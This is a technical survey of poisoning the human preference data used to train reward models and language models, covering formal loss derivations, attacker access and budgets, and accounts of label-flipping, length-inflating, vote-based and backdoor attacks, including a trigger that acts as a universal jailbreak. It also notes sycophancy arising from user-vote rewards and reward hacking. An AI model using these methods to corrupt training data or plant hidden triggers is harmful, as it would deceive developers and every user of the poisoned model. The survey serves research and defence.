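# Poisoning the human preference data behind reward models: the threat to language models and how its cost is formalised

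## How human preferences train a language model, and what it means to poison them

Preference data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the human judgements that developers use to train a language model. Most chat assistants are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Anyone who controls a share of the choices therefore has some control over what the finished model says.

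Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF once dominated the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict web text, but is now one part of that work among several. Much of the recent growth has been in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and this training needs no human preferences. Tone, helpfulness and the handling of harmful requests are harder to check by program, so developers still rely on preferences for them. Even DeepSeek's R1, which is known for its training on checkable problems, was given a final round of training that combined such problems with preference-based reward models.

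### One comparison, from annotator to finished model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the pipeline that later work copied. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model answers questions instead of merely continuing text, and it later serves as the reference policy. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and the reference policy is the model as it was before preference training.

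The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. This is quicker than judging pairs one at a time, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, some written by contractors and the rest submitted by customers. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a one-bit label marking the better answer, with no reason given. Datasets have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, uses about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert.

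The researchers then built the reward model by replacing the last layer of the fine-tuned language model with one that outputs a single number. In the final step, they trained the policy to score well with the reward model on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. At this stage, a contractor's judgement can affect the finished model only through its influence on those scores.

Feedback from a few people can greatly change how a language model answers. After training on demonstrations and rankings from a few dozen people, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that contractors preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

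### From labels to scores

To turn labels into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score r and that people pick the higher-scoring answer more often, but not always. For a prompt x and answers y and z,

P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when they differ by 2, and 98% when they differ by 4. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the chance.

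Training looks for the scores under which the labels that people actually gave are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and in practice it means minimising the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

where the sum runs over all N comparisons in the dataset.

If the reward model currently scores y two points above z, a label that agrees with this ranking adds 0.13 to the loss, and a false label that reverses it adds 2.13. The agreeing label pulls on the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.12 and the reversed label with 0.88, about seven times as hard. Labels that contradict the model pull hardest where it is most confident.

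A few reversed labels don't necessarily change which answer the reward model scores higher. If 100 people label the same pair and 88 choose answer y, the loss for that pair is lowest when y's reward exceeds the other answer's by log(88/12), or about 2. Reversing 20 of those 88 labels reduces the gap to about 0.75, and reversing 39 gives the other answer the higher reward.

Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for one pair. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) uses a public Anthropic dataset for its attacks, in which a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. The reward model compensates for having so few labels per pair by generalising, so that answers with similar internal features get similar scores. RLHF could not work without this generalisation, but it also means that a false label on one pair shifts the scores of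 answers that no attacker has touched.

### From scores to behaviour

A policy that simply chased the highest score would soon drift into strange text on which the reward model has never seen a human judgement. Developers therefore charge it for leaving the reference policy. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

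This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted according to its score. If two answers' scores differ by 2, the odds between them shift in favour of the higher-scoring one by a factor of 7.4 when β = 1 and 55 when β = 0.5. A weak pull towards the reference policy thus turns a modest distortion of the scores into a large change in behaviour. Poisoned scores can raise the probability only of answers the reference policy could already give, because an answer with zero probability under that policy stays at zero however high its score.

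Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers get around this in several ways, and each uses the preference data differently.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT and most of the RLHF poisoning experiments. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) on which the policy has diverged from a frozen copy of the reference policy. The update makes an answer more likely if it did better than a separate network, the value function, predicted. PPO does not use human labels directly. Rando and Tramèr point out that a malicious annotator can mislabel answers while the reward model is being trained, but cannot label the answers that the policy writes during PPO. The reward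 model scores those, so the attacker can influence PPO only through what the reward model learned from the mislabelled data.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. For each prompt, the developer generates several answers, scores them with the reward model and returns the top one. (N here is the number of candidate answers, not the number of comparisons in the dataset, which is also written N.) The preference data influences the output only through this final choice, so a corrupted reward model affects the output without further training. Its effect is limited, however, because it can only pick from answers the unmodified model generated.

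Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the score, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Put what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss and the result, for a pair in which the annotator preferred y to z, is

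−log σ(β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(z | x) / π_ref(z | x)]).

Each label now acts on the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

DPO still has a reward model, but it is implicit. The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) replaces the score, and anyone can compute it from the finished model and the reference model. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for answers that training has made less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of preferences a Bradley-Terry reward model could express has a matching policy when scores are written this way. False labels can therefore poison DPO too, by corrupting its implicit reward model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, analyse RLHF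 and DPO together because the two have the same optimal policy in theory.

### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning training data is an older idea than language models. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that one carefully built training example could raise the error of a small classifier of handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) studied an attacker who only reverses existing labels, up to a fixed budget.

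Poisoning preference data means deliberately altering the comparisons so that training produces the model the attacker wants. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. The attacker has a target policy and turns the clean dataset into a poisoned one. The attack succeeds if the developer's ordinary training procedure, run on the poisoned data, produces a policy within a distance ε of the target, where distance is the total difference in answer probabilities, averaged over prompts. The attacker prefers to make few changes, and the number of changes is the attack cost. A change can be a label flip, which reverses the label of an existing pair, or an injection, which adds a new pair. Some attackers have a less precise goal. The 2012 attackers only wanted to make a classifier worse, and someone could want to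 do the same to a chatbot.

Honest annotators often produce "wrong" labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts disagreement, since two people choosing independently between responses whose scores differ by 2 will agree in only 79% of cases. Poisoning differs in which labels are wrong. In one test by Xiao and colleagues, reversing 20 of 100 training labels at random raised a classifier's error from 3.2% to 4.0%, while 20 reversals chosen by their algorithm raised it to 32.4%. On a harder dataset, random reversals did more harm, raising the error from 5.1% to 9.4%, but the chosen ones raised it to 40.8%. An attacker's errors do more damage because they all push the model in the same direction, while random errors largely cancel out. Honest disagreement also makes poisoned labels harder to detect.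 The InstructGPT reward models predicted their own annotators' choices only about 72% of the time, so a developer who threw out every label that contradicted the reward model would discard more than a quarter of the honest ones.

Reward hacking can look just like poisoning, because in both cases the policy earns high scores with bad answers. A reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert stresses, and hard optimisation against a proxy exploits its flaws. A reward model that overrates long answers will produce long-winded policies even if every annotator was honest. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, someone has deliberately planted the flaw and chosen where to put it. The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits both problems to some degree, but it does not distinguish planted preferences from real ones.

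A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a finished model to ignore its safety training, without changing the model's weights. Poisoning happens before release, and its effects reach every user of the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, similarly treats poisoning and prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input) as different attacks, according to the OECD's summary. Poisoning can also make a jailbreak possible. Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt, and their trigger then worked as a jailbreak for any request.

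Finally, an attacker can poison pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language, by planting documents on the web in the hope that a developer will collect them. The model picks up the planted material by imitating it. Supervised fine-tuning has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the attacker can write the answer that the model will copy. Rando and Tramèr cite an earlier attack on supervised fine-tuning that needed only around 100 examples. An annotator who flips preference labels has much less control. They can only say which of two answers is better, without changing the prompt or either answer, and the reward model has to apply that judgement to answers the attacker will never see. For this reason, Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

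## Who could tamper with preference data, and what they could change

An attacker's power over preference data depends on which parts of a comparison they can change (their access), what they know, and how many comparisons they can reach. Papers on preference poisoning differ most in the access they assume, so a result that assumes a powerful attacker may not apply to a weak one.

### Five kinds of access

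The attackers below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Attacker | Prompts | Text of the answers | Labels | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who rates a chatbot's answers | Their own | No control | Their own votes | No control |
| Annotator who flips labels | No control | No control | Up to K existing labels | No control |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Their own | No control | Their own | No control |
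| Contributor to a public dataset | Their own | Their own | Their own | No control |
| Operator of a training platform | All | All | All | Full control |

In principle, a chatbot user has as much freedom as an annotator who writes prompts. The user ranks lower because a company can ignore a vote or mix it with millions of others, whereas an annotator's label normally goes straight into the reward model's training data. Users also cannot write the answer they vote on, so they have to get the model to produce it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) and *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) both assume this attacker. According to a summary in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), the malicious users in the second paper slip trigger words into prompts, which then enter the preference data that the company collects.

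*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an annotator who can only flip labels. This attacker cannot change the answers because the developer usually fixes them before any annotator sees them. An attacker could get this role by signing up on a crowdsourcing site, taking a job with an outsourcing firm, or bribing people who already do the work. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) assumes a similar annotator, who ranks malicious text above better answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also confines the attacker to an existing dataset, with no power to create new pairs. Flipping labels gives less precise control than attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning, where an attacker may alter a numerical reward directly, because a label has only two values and its effect on the policy is harder to predict.

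Rando and Tramèr let the annotator write prompts as well as rank the answers, so a dishonest annotator can put a trigger in the prompts. Their attack also needs the developer to reuse those prompts during PPO. They suggest that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that a single dishonest annotator could not do both, as the attack requires. The Anthropic team whose pipeline they copied had not tried this because it got good results with one person doing both jobs.

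A contributor to a public dataset can write both answers too. Hiring annotators is expensive, so many developers download preference data that others have published. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider someone who can add whole pairs to such a dataset but has no say in how developers train on it. One of the two datasets they poison, Stanford Human Preferences, takes the labels for its roughly 349,000 training pairs from the votes of Reddit users, whom no developer hired or vetted.

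The operator of a training platform sees everything a customer uploads and runs the code that trains the model. The operator that Entezami and Naseh describe only flips labels, but a real one could replace the reward model. Almost the only thing the operator cannot tamper with is the customer's own testing of the finished model.

One attacker may also hold two of these positions, or two attackers may work on the same model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and the preference data for PPO. Neither attack achieved much alone, but together they succeeded on the larger models when both used the same trigger. The PPO attacks had almost no effect when the triggers differed, as they probably would if the attackers were strangers.

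### Knowledge and budget

An attacker who can flip only a few preference labels needs information to choose the ones that will do the most damage. The gap Xiao and colleagues found between chosen and random flips shows how much this information can help.

Wu and colleagues separate an attacker's knowledge of the data from their knowledge of the model. An attacker with white-box knowledge of the data knows the entire dataset, while one with black-box knowledge knows, and can change, only part of it. An attacker with white-box knowledge of the model knows the architecture that the developer will train, but not the random numbers from which training starts. An attacker with black-box knowledge of the model knows neither.

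An attacker often has one kind of knowledge without the other. Someone who poisons a public dataset can download all of it without knowing who will train on it or with what model. A crowdworker normally sees only the pairs they label, but may know which company is paying and what sort of model it uses.

An attacker who can't control the labels can sometimes make up for it with knowledge of the reward model. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, attack image generators, which developers now also train on human preferences. An attacker who controls the labels needs no inside knowledge of the generator or the reward model. One who can only submit images for honest annotators to label must know the reward model's design and have full access to the open-source image encoder inside it. This attacker alters an image so that it looks ordinary to a person but the encoder gives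 it the features of something else. The annotators choose the image because they honestly prefer it, so the poisoned data contains no false labels.

The budget is the limit K on how many labels an attacker can change. Wu and colleagues give practical reasons for a limit: malware reaches only some users' devices, fake accounts take effort to create, and bribes cost money. The limit can still be high. If the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT had shared the ranking equally, one dishonest contractor would have controlled 2.5% of it, or about 800 prompts. One dishonest person among the millions who rate a chatbot controls a negligible share. That protects the chatbot if an attack needs a certain share of the data, but may not if it needs only a certain number of examples.

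### An attack with nothing but votes

Hillel and colleagues set out to teach a model something false using only prompts and votes. A model rarely produces the false statement on its own, so the attacker would have nothing to upvote. Their attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The outcome has to be uncertain, because rewarding an answer the model was certain to give would barely change the model. The false statement appeared often enough to upvote, in about 43% of responses from GPT-5 and about 47% from Qwen 2.5, a much smaller open model.

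The researchers simulated the voting records instead of collecting them from a live product. Of the 2,000 examples in their standard training set, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of feedback on ordinary requests. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mainly with KTO, a method that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer and does not need pairs of answers.

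Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice trials. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question the attacker wanted it to get wrong. Agreement with fake financial news rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

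The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. One hundred of them mixed with 10,000 clean ones still produced the fake financial claim in 73% of trials. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model the same way, while votes on unrelated subjects do little to push it back. Having many honest users therefore gives a company little protection on a subject that only the attacker asks about. On a popular subject, other users would presumably vote against the attacker, but the experiment did not test this.

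The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model fell back on what it already knew and did not repeat the invented facts or the fake news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, with 60% of the model's programs leaving out a security check when connecting to a website after standard training. The researchers attribute this to the model already knowing how to write such code, so that it only had to learn to prefer it, whereas a new fact has to displace an old one.

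The paper is also less informative about reward models than its title suggests, because none of its experiments used a separate one. KTO and DPO both train the policy directly. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO and KTO as comparable, but the figures differ widely. The model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice trials under DPO, compared with 51% and 65% under KTO on the same kind of question. On open questions the DPO figure was 5%.

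### A platform that flips its customers' labels

Entezami and Naseh's attacker has the most access. Many developers train with ready-made software, and one open-source library, TRL, has had more than 8 million downloads. The researchers suppose that the attacker has built a malicious platform of this kind or tampered with an existing one. A classifier hidden in the platform checks each customer's preference data. If the data concerns a subject the attacker cares about, the platform reverses labels on that subject and leaves everything else alone, so customers with other tasks get normal results.

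In the experiment, the customer wants to reduce hate speech and uploads 6,192 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. The classifier flags a quarter of them, about 1,550, as containing hate speech. The researchers flip 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the flagged pairs, which is 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. Few annotators could flip that many pairs, but an operator could do so easily.

The poisoning reduced the reward models' accuracy modestly. A reward model built on DistilBERT, a small language model, agreed with honest test labels 65.7% of the time when trained on clean data, 63.7% when a quarter of the flagged pairs were flipped, and 59.1% when all of them were. For a second reward model, built on GPT-2, agreement fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. A customer without a clean version to compare against could easily attribute such figures to noisy data.

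Entezami and Naseh also found that the poisoned reward models scored a set of texts that included hateful material higher than the clean ones did. This is weak evidence, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change a Bradley-Terry reward model's preferences.

Their test of the finished models is more convincing because it scores them all with the same clean reward model. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO, and the versions trained on poisoned rewards tended to write text that scored lower, especially when every flagged label had been flipped. But the pattern was uneven across sizes, and the largest model had only 762 million parameters. The clean reward model is also an imprecise measure, since it disagrees with people about a third of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would have been more reliable. The experiment supports the claim that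 flipping labels on one subject can push a small model in the direction the attacker wants, but it gives little indication of how far.

### The sincere dissenter

Suppose an annotator honestly believes that chatbots refuse too many requests and always marks the more permissive answer as better. An attacker who wants a permissive model could submit the same labels, and training on them would produce the same reward model. If poisoning means deliberate corruption, only the attacker has poisoned the data, but no one could tell the two cases apart from the dataset alone.

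According to Wu and colleagues, a basic weakness of preference data is that there is no external standard for whether a preference is wrong. Anyone can check whether a picture of a cat has been mislabelled as a dog, but even a person who reads every comparison cannot reliably pick out the poisoned ones, because an odd choice may simply reflect unusual tastes.

That argument is right about any single label, but a developer can collect more than one per pair. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report from Meta on its social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three people independently judge the same pairs. When the team tested a reward model against one randomly chosen label per pair, training seemed to achieve almost nothing, raising accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Agreement between annotators therefore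 gives a developer a more reliable test, even for a judgement as subjective as which reply is more engaging.

Overlap also makes it harder for an attacker to get a false label accepted. If 5% of annotators are attackers and the developer randomly assigns three people to each pair, all three will be attackers for only about one pair in 8,000, and at least two for about one in 140. But about 14% of pairs will have at least one attacker, and if the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, a single hostile vote can get a pair discarded. An attacker could use this to remove a subject from the data. Sincere dissenters would have the same effect without meaning to, and their views would disappear from the training set along with the attacker's. Meta's experiment suggests that developers gain little by requiring unanimity, because reward models trained on single, sometimes conflicting labels did about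 as well as those trained only on unanimous ones.

Some comparisons can also be checked against something other than the annotator's taste. If the instructions are to choose the less harmful answer, someone who picks working instructions for a crime has broken them, whatever they sincerely believe about free speech. Whether code contains a known security flaw is a matter of fact. Duan and colleagues describe platforms that plant comparisons with known answers among the real ones and keep a trust score for each worker. These checks catch careless people and crude attackers, but they miss someone who answers the obvious questions honestly and lies only on the subject they care about. They also miss the contributor of doctored images, whose labels are all honest.

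The dissenter also complicates the idea of attack cost, which is the number of changes between a clean dataset and a poisoned one. If a hacker alters other people's labels, the clean dataset is real and a backup may exist. If the attacker is the annotator, the clean labels are those they would have given honestly, and nobody has a record of them. There are also cases in between. Sanderson and colleagues point to research on algorithmic collective action, in which groups coordinate changes to their data to steer an algorithm. For example, if a thousand users agree to upvote answers they really do prefer, their votes are sincere but coordinated. Once someone has chosen a dataset to call clean, the same mathematics applies to these users as to any attacker, but it can't be used to determine whether they are attackers.

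### How exposed real systems are

None of these papers reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning the preference data of a deployed model. The researchers attacked their own copies of data and models, and Duan and colleagues say that an attacker's access to the annotation workforce is a premise of their work, "not a verifiable fact". The argument for taking the threat seriously is based on how companies train their models.

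Preference reward models were still central to a very large product, Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of these chatbots. The main reward for reinforcement learning came from Bradley-Terry reward models with 70 billion parameters, trained on the choices of trained annotators. Meta also trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue a conversation, but decided that these were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, for instance, when the chatbot was saying something flattering. Meta used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for later training, so users' votes still had some indirect influence.

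Meta also removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character at 3% of the selected conversations. The aim was to keep the data varied, but these steps would also hinder an attacker who sends hundreds of similar prompts.

OpenAI has given user votes a more direct role. In its April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models how to behave. An update released that month had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a new reward signal based on user votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

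The episode shows that OpenAI used ordinary users' votes to train one of the most widely used chatbots, and that the company's usual checks did not stop the bad update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. There was no attacker, and OpenAI did not isolate how much of the change came from the votes, so the episode does not show that one person or a small group could have produced such a shift on purpose.

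Image generators have become more exposed to tampering with preference data as they have adopted RLHF. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 popular generators. They found none that reported using RLHF before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 used it.

Some developers now have AI models write the preference labels. An attacker might be able to fool an AI judge or poison its training data, but can't bribe it. There is little evidence on such attacks. Duan and colleagues note that their doctored images would work in such a system only if the AI judge preferred them, and they did not test whether it would.

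Training on problems that a program can check uses no preference labels. Such training commonly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores can come from any source, so Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO is essentially immune to preference poisoning holds only when a program supplies them. Meta ran GRPO on scores from its preference reward model, which left the chatbots as dependent on annotators as PPO would have.

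When a program scores the answers, a dishonest annotator or voter can no longer corrupt the rewards, but a contributor who can add prompts to the dataset can still poison the training. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor this way with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the data, without altering the program that checked the answers. When the trigger was present, the models' safety performance fell by an average of 73%.

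## Attacks that change which answers the reward model favours

An attacker may want to change how a model answers everyone, with no secret trigger in the prompt. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, and a vandal might want harmful answers to score well. Three groups of researchers tested such attacks in 2023 and 2024 on language models with at most 13 billion parameters. Those models are far behind current ones, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, though the reasons the attacks worked or failed may carry over better.

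### Promoting and demoting an answer

Wu and colleagues define two goals for an attacker. In a promotion attack, the attacker picks a target answer and tries to make the reward model score it above as many other answers as possible. In a demotion attack, the attacker tries to make the model score it below the others. A firm might promote its own product or demote a competitor's, and someone else might demote accurate information about vaccines.

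Let c be the target answer and z an answer drawn at random from those the reward model will have to score. A promotion attack chooses at most K label flips to maximise

Pr[r(c) ≥ r(z)],

where r is the reward model that results from training on the altered data. A demotion attack minimises the same probability.

Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level optimisation problem, because the attacker picks the flips but the developer's training run determines the scores. To know exactly what a set of flips achieves, the attacker would have to train a reward model on the altered data. Each label is either flipped or not, so the attacker cannot start with a tiny change and adjust it. There are more than 10^264 ways to choose 90 labels out of 30,000, so the attacker cannot try them all.

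The definition fits language models imperfectly because the random answer z can respond to a different prompt from the target, whereas a policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt. An attack that raised the score of every answer to one prompt would do well by this measure but leave the policy's behaviour unchanged. Tests on the finished policy are therefore better evidence of an attack's success than the reward model's scores.

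### Two ways to choose the labels

In gradient-based attacks, the attacker treats each label as a number that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and calculates how a slight change in the label would affect the trained reward model's scores. The probability above jumps when one answer's score overtakes another's, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth goal, the target's score minus the average score of the other answers.

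The calculation is short for a linear reward model, r(y) = θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is a fixed list of d features and θ holds their weights. Let v be the feature difference of one pair and o its label, with o = 1 if the first answer won. The slope of the loss is zero at the end of training, and differentiating that condition gives

∂θ/∂o = H⁻¹v,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The attacker's goal then changes at the rate (φ(c) − φ̄) · H⁻¹v, where φ̄ is the average of the other answers' features. A flip helps most when the answer that lost the original comparison differs from the winner in the same way that the target differs from a typical answer. Multiplying by H⁻¹ discounts directions in which the dataset already holds plenty of evidence.

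The attacker repeats this from several random starting points, because they do not know which one the developer will use, then averages the results and flips the K labels with the largest averages. This is hard to scale because H has a row and a column for every parameter, which comes to about 5 × 10^19 entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues could therefore run these attacks only on small reward models or on compressed inputs, some of them reduced to 20 numbers.

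Similarity-based attacks are much simpler. To promote an answer, the attacker finds the K comparisons whose losing answers most resemble the target and flips them so that those answers win. To demote an answer, the attacker flips comparisons in which a similar answer won. The reward model gives similar answers similar scores, so the target's score rises or falls with theirs. Wu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the raw inputs, the clean reward model's internal features, or its scores. Comparing raw inputs requires no knowledge of the reward model. An annotator could do something similar by eye, so the researchers consider the simplicity of these attacks a practical concern.

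Neither approach tells the attacker which answers the target will eventually compete with. Wu and colleagues use answers from the dataset as a sample and prove that a large enough sample is a reliable guide. If the sample contains more than

(64/ε²) · [2(d + 1) ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ)]

answers, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the attack that does best on the sample comes within ε of the best possible attack on new answers. The required sample grows only in proportion to d, so attackers have a sound reason to tune their flips to answers they can see.

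The theorem does not show how many flips an attack needs, and it would hold even if the best attack with K flips achieved nothing. It also assumes that the attacker has found the best flips for the sample, which neither family of attacks guarantees, and the proof fits linear reward models better than networks in which every layer is trained. With 20 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives a required sample of about 1.3 million answers. With 4,096 features, the width of LLaMA-7B's last layer, the requirement rises to about 250 million, while the language dataset in the experiments had only 30,000 comparisons. The theorem therefore does little to explain why the attacks on language models succeeded in the experiments.

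### Ninety labels out of 30,000

For their language experiment, Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to follow instructions. They then turned it into a reward model using PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public dataset in which annotators marked the less harmful of two answers. They chose a hard task for the attacks, which was to promote the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest. Only similarity-based attacks were practical on a model of this size.

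Flipping about 90 labels (0.3%) was enough for the attack to succeed completely at both tasks. The reward model's accuracy on unpoisoned test comparisons hardly fell, and the defences the researchers tried made little difference.

They then ran RLHF with poisoned reward models. This time the target was a randomly chosen answer that the policy picked less than 1% of the time before the attack. After the attack, the policy picked it 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%. The 0.3% figure describes only the reward model, and the smallest attack they report carrying through to a policy used more than three times as many flips. They ran the language experiment only once because it took so much computing, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random start.

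Wu and colleagues attribute the success of so few flips to the dataset. It draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, and many comparisons therefore contain identical ones. The target often has many copies or near-copies, and flipping their labels amounts to relabelling the target itself.

Their other experiments fit this explanation. For simulated robots, the reward model compared short clips of random movement, which are unlikely to repeat. Even with 10% of labels flipped, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time for one robot and just over 50% for the other two. On Atari games, the best attack reached nearly 50% success with 5% of labels flipped. A reward model trained on Amazon product reviews was easier to attack, with 60–70% success when 1% of labels were flipped and complete success at 5%. Each result comes from five runs. But the tasks differ from the language experiment in many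 ways besides repetition, including the type and size of the reward model. Removing the duplicates from the safety data and repeating the attack would be a more direct test.

The attacker in the language experiment could also choose which labels to flip from anywhere in the dataset. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators produced the full safety dataset, so four dishonest ones would control nearly 6% of it. That is far more than 0.3%, but they would not necessarily control the right comparisons. If the work was divided equally and at random, each annotator would have labelled only one or two of the 90 comparisons that the attack flipped. A hacker who can edit the finished dataset could carry out this attack much more easily than a few annotators could, unless the annotators can choose what they label.

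### Making every answer longer

Wang and colleagues designed RankPoison to change a model's general behaviour rather than promote one answer. The attack makes the model write longer answers, which cost more because companies commonly charge by the token. The attacker also wants the model to stay about as safe as before, so that nobody investigates.

RankPoison selects which preference labels to flip in three steps. It first finds the comparisons in which the shorter answer won, since reversing those rewards length. It then keeps the pairs whose answers score closest under a clean reward model. Reversing a label changes that pair's loss by exactly the gap between the scores, so these flips conflict least with the model's existing safety scores. Finally, it flips the remaining pairs whose answers differ most in length.

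The researchers flipped about 16,500 labels, 5% of a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random among comparisons that the shorter answer had won, the average was 74 tokens. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for the model trained on random flips.

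The share of harmful answers rose by a third, from 7.4% to 9.9%, so the model did not stay quite as safe as the researchers' summary suggests. Without the step that protects safety, the average answer grew to 116 tokens but 16.7% of answers were harmful, so an attacker who wants longer answers runs a greater risk of being noticed. In a similar test on LLaMA-13B, answers grew from 68 tokens to 85, and the harmful share rose only from 4.7% to 5.4%.

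The attack failed when the researchers flipped 1% of the labels, and they estimated that it needed at least about 3%. Kusaka and colleagues later found that attacks of this kind can succeed with fewer flips. Flipping more than 5% made RankPoison less effective, apparently because it ran out of comparisons with a large difference in length. The researchers also used the method to favour exclamation marks, which raised the share of answers containing one from 1.7% to 76%.

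### Praise and criticism of a chosen name

Baumgärtner and colleagues let the attacker add new comparisons, including the text of the answers. The aim was to make a model mention a chosen company, group or cause and praise or criticise it. They tested both praise and criticism of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, on each of two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

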